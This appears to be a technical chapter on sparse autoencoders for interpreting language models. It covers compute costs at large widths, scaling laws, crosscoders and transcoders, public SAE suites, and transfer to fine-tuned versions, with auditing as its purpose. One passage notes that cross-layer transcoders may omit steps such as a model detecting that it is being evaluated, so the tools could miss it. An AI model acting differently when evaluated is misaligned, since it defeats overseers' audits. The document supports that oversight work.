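Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection often has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If an SAE's N live latents cover the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts will have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

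By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. A language model can easily learn such a concept. Meta trained Llama-3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would contain about 15,000 examples of it.

The test does not show whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in the language model's, because the two frequencies were very similar for Claude 3 Sonnet. In the earlier comparison, SAEs trained on chat text and on web text differed sharply in how well they captured refusal, which suggests that the SAE's own training text matters a great deal.

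### The cost of a billion latents

An SAE has two large matrices, each with d × M weights, where d is the width of the residual stream and M is the number of latents. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, use the standard estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training an ordinary dense SAE therefore takes about

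6 × 2dM = 12·d·M operations per token.

For Llama-3.1 8B, with d = 4,096 and a million latents, training takes about 4.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or about 8 × 10²⁰ over 16 billion tokens, the number used for the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries. By the same rule of six operations per weight and token, Llama's own pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Training a dictionary of a million latents at one site would therefore take about 0.1% as much computation as training the model did.

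These figures allow 16,000 tokens per latent, so a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 16,000 times. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of latents. Training a billion latents would take about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,100 times the compute used to pretrain Llama. The dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as Llama, and would need 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama.

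The result depends heavily on how fast we assume the training data must grow with the number of latents, M. Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens their SAEs needed before reconstruction stopped improving. The number grew only as M^0.6 for GPT-2 small and M^0.65 for GPT-4. The table compares three assumptions for a billion latents on Llama, each scaled up from 16 billion tokens for a million latents.

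| Growth of training data | Tokens | Operations | Compared with pretraining | Examples of a one-in-a-billion concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 1.1 times | 16 |
| As M^0.65 | 1.4 trillion | 7 × 10²⁵ | about 100 times | 1,400 |
| In proportion to M | 16 trillion | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 times | 16,000 |

Sixteen examples are probably too few to form a latent, but nobody has shown that 16,000 are necessary. Gao and colleagues say their trend must break down eventually, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. They also measured average reconstruction, which can level off before rare features have latents. The middle row is therefore plausible but probably optimistic. Replaying stored activations would reduce the number of distinct activations needed, but not the number of operations.

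The estimate also assumes that no latents die and that the threshold rule, which was observed in Claude 3 Sonnet, applies to Llama-3.1 8B and still holds at about 30 times the width of the largest dictionary tested. A model with 8 billion parameters may not represent a billion separate concepts, in which case much of the dictionary would be used for something else.

### Combinations of broader latents

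A rare concept may not need its own latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together specify New York City. A thousand latents for kinds of thing and a thousand for places could distinguish up to a million combinations. The reconstruction may therefore preserve which London borough a text is about even when no single latent represents that borough.

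This means narrow dictionaries don't necessarily lose the information, but it is still hard to find. Someone searching for a rare concept has to know which combination of latents to look for, and each of those latents also fires on many unrelated passages. Steering is harder too, because raising the latent for "in New York state" would also affect what the model writes about Buffalo and Albany. A classifier could learn the right combination from labelled examples, but one could also train a classifier on the raw activations, without a dictionary.

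### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how an SAE's loss falls as researchers add latents, data or compute. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of width (the number of latents) and training length, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. That loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width and number of training steps also followed power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. The researchers used this analysis to decide how long to train the 34-million-latent dictionary.

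Since compute is proportional to width times training steps, each latent gets fewer training tokens as the budget grows. This reduces the loss efficiently, because the loss depends mostly on common features, but it is less suitable for finding rare concepts, which need enough examples to be learned.

Gao and colleagues found a similar law for GPT-4:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Here L is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ten times as much compute reduces the second term by 18%, and halving that term takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. The first term, 0.09, is error that no amount of compute removes. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of an activation may be unstructured noise, or may have structure that this kind of SAE can't capture.

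They also fitted a law for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, with n latents of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second exponential is the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became. The formula gives the following values for GPT-4.

| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
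|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The fit used dictionaries with fewer than a million latents, so the lower rows are extrapolations. They suggest that going from a million to a billion latents would reduce the error by about as much as going from 32,768 to a million did. A researcher who cared only about average reconstruction would have little reason to train a billion-latent dictionary, since the error would already be approaching its limit at a million.

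Reconstruction error is also an imperfect way to compare widths. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction. It could then reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but it would explain nothing. They therefore tested whether individual latents could detect known properties of text, such as language or sentiment, in 61 classification tasks. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better.

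The number of latents needed also depends on the language model. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active latents on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture. SAEs trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. Larger models also usually have a wider residual stream, so each latent takes more compute to train. A dictionary size that works for Llama-3.1 8B therefore cannot be assumed to work for a model with a trillion parameters.

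### Curved families of features

Extra latents are useful only if they represent something new. In the Claude dictionaries, some extra latents came from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broader one. Others were new, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) consider one way most of the extra latents could be wasted. Some features form curved families, called feature manifolds, like the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from an artificial circle, 4 latents covered it coarsely. With 8 and then 24 latents, each latent covered a shorter arc and the loss fell further, but a reader learns little more about the circle from 24 latents than from 4.

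Their model treats training as a division of latents among features. Suppose feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and assigning n latents to it leaves a loss L(n). Training should then divide N latents so as to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ L(nᵢ)

If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent, and the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features. This fits the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. For a curved family of features, however, the loss L(n) with n latents may fall gradually, as n^(−β). Adding one more latent then lowers the total loss by about pᵢ · β · n^(−β−1), where pᵢ is the family's frequency. If the family is common enough, this can be more than the gain from using that latent for a new but rare feature.

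The outcome depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N, when α is smaller than β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a thousand times as many latents would find only about 126 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curved family, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

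Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, but their evidence is mostly against it. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre. Real features vary in strength, however, and when the researchers let the distance from the centre vary too, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. A curved family of this kind would use only a small number of latents.

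The value of α is less certain. Michaud and colleagues estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing frequencies of latents in two Gemma SAEs, assuming that each latent matches one feature. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. By their definition, the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and suggest the harmless case.

They also looked directly for crowded latents. If many latents covered one curved family, neighbouring latents would have almost identical directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such close neighbours. One dictionary of 262,000 latents contained some pairs with a cosine above 0.97, but one latent in each pair was dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had started to cover a curved family there and then stopped.

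### Cheaper dictionaries

Training takes 12·d·M operations per token if it computes everything for every latent, even though only a few are active. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that skip the inactive latents in the decoder and in all the gradients. The encoder's forward pass still has to compute every latent's pre-activation to find the largest, which takes 2·d·M operations, so the kernels reduce computation by at most a factor of six. They don't reduce quality, so they are worth using when training any wide dictionary.

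Large dictionaries also need a lot of memory. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments. With their dictionary of 16 million latents, a batch of that size would produce about 2 trillion pre-activations, which would fill more than 4 terabytes at 16 bits each. The researchers split the dictionary into 512 parts to spread the load over many GPUs.

Switch SAEs, designed by Mudide and colleagues, also reduce the encoder's computation. They divide the dictionary into smaller SAEs, called experts, and a small learned network, the router, sends each activation to one of them. With 64 experts, each activation passes through a sixty-fourth of the dictionary. On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reconstructed activations as well as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute.

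At the same width, however, Switch SAEs did worse than TopK SAEs. A concept that appears in many contexts may need a latent in several experts, and 5 to 10% of the latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in a TopK SAE. The loss of quality was small on the residual stream and larger on attention and MLP outputs. In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, explained variance was 95.5% with 8 experts and 96.1% for TopK. Duplicates also make auditing harder, because an auditor has to find every copy of a latent before concluding that a concept is absent from a text.

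In theory, using sparse kernels and 64 experts together would reduce the compute needed for a billion latents on Llama from 1,100 times its pretraining compute to about 3 times. That is still far too much for one site in one model, and the routed dictionary would have to be wider to make up for its duplicates.

Mixture-of-experts language models already have a router, which sends each token to a few of the many MLPs, or experts, in a layer. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 latents. Gemma uses eight experts per token, so only 4,096 of the 65,536 latents are candidates for each token. The SAE explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with the same number of weights, which did not use the experts' identities and chose from all 65,536 latents, explained 48.1%.

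Part of this advantage may come from the architecture, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions. Training took about 10% longer than for the control, even though there were fewer candidates. Bistras and Johnson used only 10 million tokens and did not test whether people could interpret the latents. The design is promising because many of the largest models now use experts, but so far it has improved reconstruction without shortening training.

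*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) makes the encoder smaller by building latents from pairs of units. In a group with 4 units of one kind and 4 of another, the encoder computes 8 values, and the 16 possible pairs supply 16 latents, each of which can fire only if both of its units are active. The method reduced the encoder's operations by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than 1%, and absorption also tended to fall. The researchers tested dictionaries of 16,000 to 65,000 latents. A reduction of this size helps, but it does little to make a billion latents computationally practical.

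*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, published in July 2026, describes a way to reduce storage instead. Each latent's direction has only a few nonzero entries, at positions chosen at random before training. With 7 nonzero entries out of 2,048 per latent, a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Qwen2.5-3B had 293 times fewer learned decoder values than a dense one. When the model ran on the sparse dictionary's reconstructions, the dictionary scored 84% as high as the dense SAE at preserving the model's predictions. For Llama-3.2 1B, the figure was only about 60%.

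At layer 12 of Llama-3.2 1B, a dense dictionary with only 240 latents preserved the model's predictions better than an expander SAE with 16,384 latents and the same number of learned decoder values. Most of this gap came from the expander's encoder, and the gap nearly disappeared when a slower search algorithm chose the active latents instead. In tests on Pythia-70M, two language models also rated expander latents with 7 decoder entries each as clearly less coherent than dense ones. Expander SAEs have so far been shown to save storage but not training compute, and the widest dictionary tested was far too small to show whether the design can find rare concepts.

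### Picking a width

The table gives rough resource requirements for one site in Llama-3.1 8B, with dense training and 16,000 tokens per latent. The last column assumes a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Live latents | Rarest concept with an even chance of a latent | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | once in 33,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 |
| 1 million | once in 1 million | 8 × 10²⁰ | 550 |
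| 16 million | once in 16 million | 2 × 10²³ | 140,000 |
| 1 billion | once in 1 billion | 8 × 10²⁶ | 550 million |

These figures exclude the compute needed to run Llama to produce the activations. That is several times the compute needed to train the smallest dictionary, but it adds little to the total for dictionaries with a million latents or more.

A dictionary of 16,000 to 65,000 latents is a sensible choice for browsing common concepts, testing code or following broad topics in a conversation. He and colleagues used these two sizes for Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller size may be preferable for attention outputs, where the 65,000-latent SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently than the 16,000-latent ones with the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that the extra latents split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this explanation.

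Someone looking for a particular rare concept should change the SAE's training text before increasing its width. If the concept appears once in 100 million tokens of web text, the SAE needs 100 million latents under the threshold rule. In a collection where the concept appears once in 10,000 tokens, tens of thousands might be enough, provided that the language model already represents the concept and that the threshold depends on frequency in the SAE's own training text. But such a dictionary may describe the model poorly on other text.

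The best dictionary width for removing knowledge from a model depends on the model. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four small models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, which is the rise in the model's loss on questions about that author divided by the rise on questions about the others.

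| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 16,000 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 64,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Wider dictionaries clearly helped in the two largest models, but not in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty fixed and used the old ReLU design, so L0 may have changed with width. Still, Llama-3.1 8B is larger than any model they tested, so the results favour using at least 64,000 latents for this kind of work on it.

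An open-ended search for unexpected behaviour needs the widest dictionary the budget allows. Its report should include the number of live latents, because a missing latent is very weak evidence that the model lacks a concept rarer than the threshold. For example, an auditor who finds no latent for a particular nerve agent in a dictionary of 32,768 has learned almost nothing about whether the model contains information about it.

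In each case, it helps to list a few hundred relevant concepts before training, estimate their frequencies and train two or three dictionaries whose widths differ by a factor of four. The researcher can then count how many of the concepts have a latent at each width, as Templeton and colleagues did. The count needs a baseline, because a wider dictionary also produces more matches by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which matches latents to labelled concepts in images, subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same width. In one set of tests on a vision model, the corrected score for BatchTopK peaked at 512 latents and then fell, while the score for TopK generally kept rising up to 2,048. If the corrected count stops rising, a wider dictionary is unlikely to be worth training for those concepts.

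## Covering every layer and every version of a large model

The costs in the previous section are for one site in one model. Llama-3.1 8B has 96 commonly used sites, three in each layer, and following a computation from the prompt to the answer requires reading many of them. The dictionaries may also stop fitting when the developer retrains the model.

### Why one dictionary does not fit every layer

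Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Even so, a dictionary trained after layer 16 may not work after layer 20, because the direction that represents a feature can change between layers. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one network on all layers of an 18-layer model at once, giving each latent a separate direction for every layer. Most latents' directions were far more similar from layer to layer than chance would produce, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents persisted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly.

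MLPs may cause some of this drift. The researchers also compared the residual stream just before an MLP with what the MLP adds to it. Some latents appeared only in the input, some only in the output, and some in both. The shared latents often had quite different directions in the input and output, so the MLP seems to pass on many features with the same meaning but in a new direction. An encoder fitted to the old direction would underestimate the strength of such a feature or miss it.

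Other features do not exist until some layer computes them. One latent in the MLP's output fired on words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents that each fired on one such word. A dictionary trained on activations from before that MLP might therefore have latents for the separate words but not for the category.

### The cost of a whole model

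If a researcher trains a dictionary of M latents on T tokens at each of S sites, the total number of operations is roughly

12·d·M·T·S + 2·P·T

where d is the width of the activations and P is the number of parameters the language model uses for each token. The first term is the cost of training the dictionaries. The second is the cost of running the language model, and it appears only once because a single forward pass produces the activations for every site.

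Training sparse autoencoders at all 96 sites in Llama-3.1 8B, with a million latents and 16 billion tokens per site, would take about 8 × 10²² floating-point operations, or 10 to 11% of the compute Meta used for pretraining. Running the model once to collect the activations would take only 0.3% as much compute as the training. But one run is enough only if the researcher trains all 96 autoencoders at once or stores 12.6 petabytes of activations. Rerunning the model for each site, stopping at that site, would add about 16% to the total.

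The cost rises steeply with the number of latents. The table assumes 16,000 training tokens per latent, as before.

| Latents per site | Operations for 96 sites | Compared with pretraining | Weights in all dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 26 billion |
| 1 million | 8 × 10²² | 10% | 790 billion |
| 3 million | 7 × 10²³ | about equal | 2.4 trillion |
| 16 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | 27 times | 13 trillion |

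Templeton and colleagues judged in 2024 that finding all the features in all layers of a model would take much more compute than training the model. The table supports this judgment if "all the features" includes rare ones. For Llama, training the autoencoders would take as much compute as pretraining at about 3 million latents per site, or about 4 million if the data requirement grows more slowly, as Gao and colleagues measured. Sparse kernels, which skip inactive latents, could raise that number to 7 or 8 million. The largest Claude dictionary had more live latents than that and still seemed to lack latents for many London boroughs. However, covering only the common concepts at every site takes almost no compute compared with pretraining.

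Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite for the Gemma 2 models, provides a real figure to compare with these estimates. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. In the release announcement, they put it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, excluding compute for the larger model whose predictions Gemma learned from. Both figures come to between 6 and 7 × 10²² operations.

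That is close to the estimate for a million latents at every site in Llama, although most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries have 131,072 latents or fewer. The total is this high partly because the researchers trained most dictionaries at several sparsity levels, which turned about 400 SAEs into more than 2,000. They also used more data per latent: 61,000 tokens for the dictionaries of 131,072 latents and 244,000 for the smallest ones. By the formula above, training one dictionary of 131,072 latents at each of Gemma 2 9B's 126 sites would have taken only a little over 1% of that model's training compute.

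### Why a bigger model can be cheaper to cover

A language model's total size affects the compute needed to train a dictionary only through the forward passes. The width of the model's activations matters much more, and it grows far more slowly than the number of parameters. Kimi K2 has about 125 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1 8B, but its residual stream is only 1.75 times as wide. Training a dictionary with the same number of latents and training tokens would therefore take 1.75 times as much compute, excluding the forward passes.

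A model with more parameters can have a narrower residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on the residual stream at every layer of seven models. One of these, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Another, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers and a width of 2,048. For the same number of latents and tokens, training a dictionary on one layer of the 30B model takes half as much compute as for the 8B model, and covering all its layers takes two-thirds as much. The forward passes also take less compute, because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters on each token, while the 8B model uses all of its parameters.

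The Qwen team gave the 30B model dictionaries of up to 128,000 latents, compared with 64,000 for the 8B model, to capture finer distinctions. Doubling the number of latents cancels the compute saved by the 30B model's narrower residual stream, so these dictionaries take as much compute per token as those for the 8B model. The larger dictionaries may well be necessary, since a narrower stream does not reduce the number of concepts a model has learned, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error.

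### Features that span several layers

Separate dictionaries for every layer also make the results hard to read, because a feature that persists through ten layers may appear as ten different latents. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which two features are present across five layers and combine to form another in the third and fourth. Ideal SAEs for each layer would contain 13 latents in total: five copies of each original feature and three of the new one. Many of the connections between these latents would show only that a feature had persisted from one layer to the next.

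Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, two neighbouring layers can also work almost in parallel, each computing part of a feature. The researchers call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one layer's MLP output would capture only that layer's part.

A crosscoder deals with both problems by learning one set of latents for many layers. If xₗ is the activation at layer l, a crosscoder computes

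f = ReLU(Σₗ W_enc,l xₗ + b_enc)

x̂ₗ = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

and training minimises

Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ,ₗ‖

where dᵢ,ₗ is the direction of latent i at layer l. Latents count as the same feature if they fire on the same tokens, so their directions may change with depth. The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's directions over all layers, which keeps the total comparable with the loss of separate SAEs.

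A crosscoder with F latents over L layers needs an encoder and a decoder matrix for every layer. Training it therefore takes as much compute as training L SAEs with F latents each, although those SAEs would have L times as many latents in total. In the 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 SAEs with the same total number of latents, because it did not have to store each feature that persists across layers many times. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it needed far fewer active latents than the 18 SAEs combined to describe the whole model's activity at a given error.

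Lindsey and colleagues tried to keep this advantage with less compute by restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss fell steadily as the window widened, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit. They also trained crosscoders in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. This prevents information from a later layer from explaining an earlier one, which matters when tracing causes.

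### Cross-layer transcoders

To trace how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to describe what its layers compute as well as what the residual stream contains. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output through a sparse set of latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

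ŷₗ = Σ W_(k→l) f_k, summed over all layers k up to l

Here ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l, and f_k lists the latents that read from layer k. Researchers can then replace the real MLPs with these predictions and study the resulting simpler model.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents in total on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest of its transcoders, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, they tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. For a single prompt, they can add the remaining error back in, and the modified model then gives exactly the original output.

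They use the result to draw attribution graphs, which show how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer. For example, when the 18-layer model completes an acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents that promote each word's first letter. The graphs do not show why attention moved information from one token to another. Still, Ameisen and colleagues consider the large amount of initial training worthwhile, because the circuits are simpler and anyone can reuse the transcoder on new prompts.

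That simplicity may sometimes be false. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments on a small logical network whose true computation was known. Cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of direct, one-step effects. Suppose a model uses A to compute B and then B to compute C. A latent that reads A can write directly to the layer that produces C. The output is still correct, but the explanation omits B, and the usual sparsity penalties can favor this omission because it saves an active latent.

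There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that a cross-layer description probably differs from the causal steps in the underlying model. An auditor should therefore test an apparent shortcut by intervening in the original model, particularly if the missing step might be something like detecting that the model is being evaluated.

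### How Gemma Scope 2 reduced the cost

In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's latents need a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. With L layers, that makes L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, so the weights and computation grow roughly with the square of the number of layers. Llama-3.1 8B would need 528 decoder matrices instead of 32. With 32,768 latents per layer, they would contain 71 billion weights, about nine times as many as Llama.

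McDougall and colleagues faced the same growth in Gemma Scope 2, the suite for Google's Gemma 3 models. They used sparse kernels, which save more computation here than in an ordinary SAE because most of the operations are in the decoders. In the Llama example, the decoders take 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token in the forward pass if they process every latent. With sparse kernels, they take about 2 × 10⁷ if only 150 latents are active and each writes to an average of 16.5 layers. The encoders still take 9 × 10⁹, but that number grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

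The kernels work best when the number of active latents is fixed in advance. McDougall and colleagues say they typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK, then converted them to JumpReLU for use. Elsewhere in the paper, they call this an experiment and say that extending the kernels to JumpReLU training brought no benefit at their scale. So it is unclear how much the kernels reduced the compute needed to train the released models.

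Sparse kernels do not reduce the number of weights, so McDougall and colleagues split the latents and their decoders across many chips to fit the weights in memory. They mostly avoided splitting the data, because if each chip had held a full copy of the decoders and processed its own share of the data, the chips would have had to exchange gradients for every weight at each step. Each chip selects the most active of its own latents, which is fast but can give a slightly worse selection than comparing latents across all the chips.

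Training also started from existing single-layer SAEs. Joining these SAEs together produced many duplicates, because several layers had a latent for much the same concept. To remove them, McDougall and colleagues went through the layers in order. Each time they chose a latent, they removed from every later SAE the latent whose encoder best matched the chosen latent's decoder direction. Matryoshka training helped, because it had already placed the more general latents first in each SAE. The combined model began with a high L0, which they lowered to its target over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, so the single-layer SAEs had apparently already found much of what the crosscoder would otherwise have had to learn.

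Even with these savings, McDougall and colleagues trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained crosscoders for all five sizes, but each covers only four layers, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth.

### The public suites

Anyone studying an open model should check for existing dictionaries before training new ones. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B, with two sizes at each of four positions in all 32 layers. The table compares this suite with the main alternatives.

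| Suite | Models | Sites | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; three layers each of 27B and 9B chat | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; only the residual stream for 27B and 9B chat; transcoders for 2B | 16,000 to 131,000; up to 1 million at selected layers of 2B and 9B |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1 8B base, all layers | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 |
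| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat, all layers | as Llama Scope, plus crosscoders on four layers; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7B to 35B, all layers | residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 chat models: 1.7B and 4B, all layers; 8B, first nine layers | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; only the residual stream for 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 |

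None of these suites has a million latents at every site. If the threshold rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applies to Llama, the widest Llama Scope dictionaries would have a 50% chance of containing a concept that appears once in about 130,000 tokens. Researchers can use these suites to follow common concepts through the whole model, but not to search for rare ones.

The suites also differ in how closely they match the models people use. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base versions, and the Qwen team trained its SAEs on private pretraining data. He, Wang and colleagues used chat models and a public collection of educational web text for the Qwen3-Instruct suite. The public text makes the suite easier to reproduce, but it contains no conversations, so these SAEs may still lack latents for behaviour that appears mainly in chat.

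As a compromise, an auditor can train wide dictionaries at a few residual-stream layers. Four dictionaries of a million latents each would take about 0.4% of Llama's pretraining compute. In Lindsey and colleagues' 18-layer model, most latents were strongest at one layer, but many remained substantial across most of the others. Dictionaries at widely spaced layers should therefore catch many features, though they will miss some that are confined to a few layers. The auditor can train dictionaries on attention and MLP outputs later, when they want to know which part of the model produced a feature.

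### Fine-tuning and new versions

Most public suites were built for base models, while most users talk to fine-tuned chat models. A developer may also update a chat model several times a year. Retraining 96 dictionaries after each update would be expensive, so it matters how well the old ones work on the new model.

Lieberum and colleagues tested base-model SAEs on 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. When the chat model ran on the SAEs' reconstructions, its prediction error rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The base-model SAEs compared less favourably on reconstruction error. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat features that have little effect on the next token.

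This comparison may make the transfer look better than it is. The chat model's SAEs were trained on ordinary pretraining documents with chat formatting added, so neither set of SAEs was trained on real conversations. The earlier Qwen1.5 experiment also suggests that a base SAE can preserve the chat model's predictions on average but still lack a useful latent for refusal.

Other researchers tested dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Mistral 7B. The base model's SAE explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for an SAE trained on the chat model. It failed badly on the few tokens whose activation vectors had extremely large norms. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixed most of this failure and raised the variance explained to 65%, even with those tokens included. Training the SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens. The transfer failed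 for the original Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually heavily between the base and chat versions.

McDougall and colleagues likewise made all the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 by training the base SAEs further. This speeds up training and lets researchers compare the two versions directly, because each latent keeps its place in the dictionary. But an SAE cannot learn much about rare features from a short update, since five million tokens contain only about five examples of a feature that appears once in a million tokens.

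Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose in *Feature Drift* that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model transfer to its fine-tuned versions because the base model's features remain relevant, though fine-tuning changes their distribution. The earlier explanation was that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. If the new explanation is right, a latent might keep its meaning but fire more or less often than before. Anyone using that latent as an alarm would then need to set a new threshold after each update, even if the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well.

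An SAE trained on the base model also has no latents for features that fine-tuning creates. To look for such features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model together. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents were specific to the base model, and a similar number to the fine-tuned one. Almost all the others had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts differently.

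Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things. Most of the latents that existed only after fine-tuning, which an auditor would particularly want to understand, had no obvious meaning. A list of them is therefore a starting point for an investigation, but it does not yet explain what fine-tuning changed.

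A model pretrained from scratch is a harder case. Its activations use different coordinates and may have a different width, so an SAE trained on an earlier model can't read them directly. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a map between two models' residual streams, consisting of a matrix multiplication and an offset. They used it to convert the weights of a smaller model's SAE for a larger model. Starting from the converted weights reduced the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by up to 50%.

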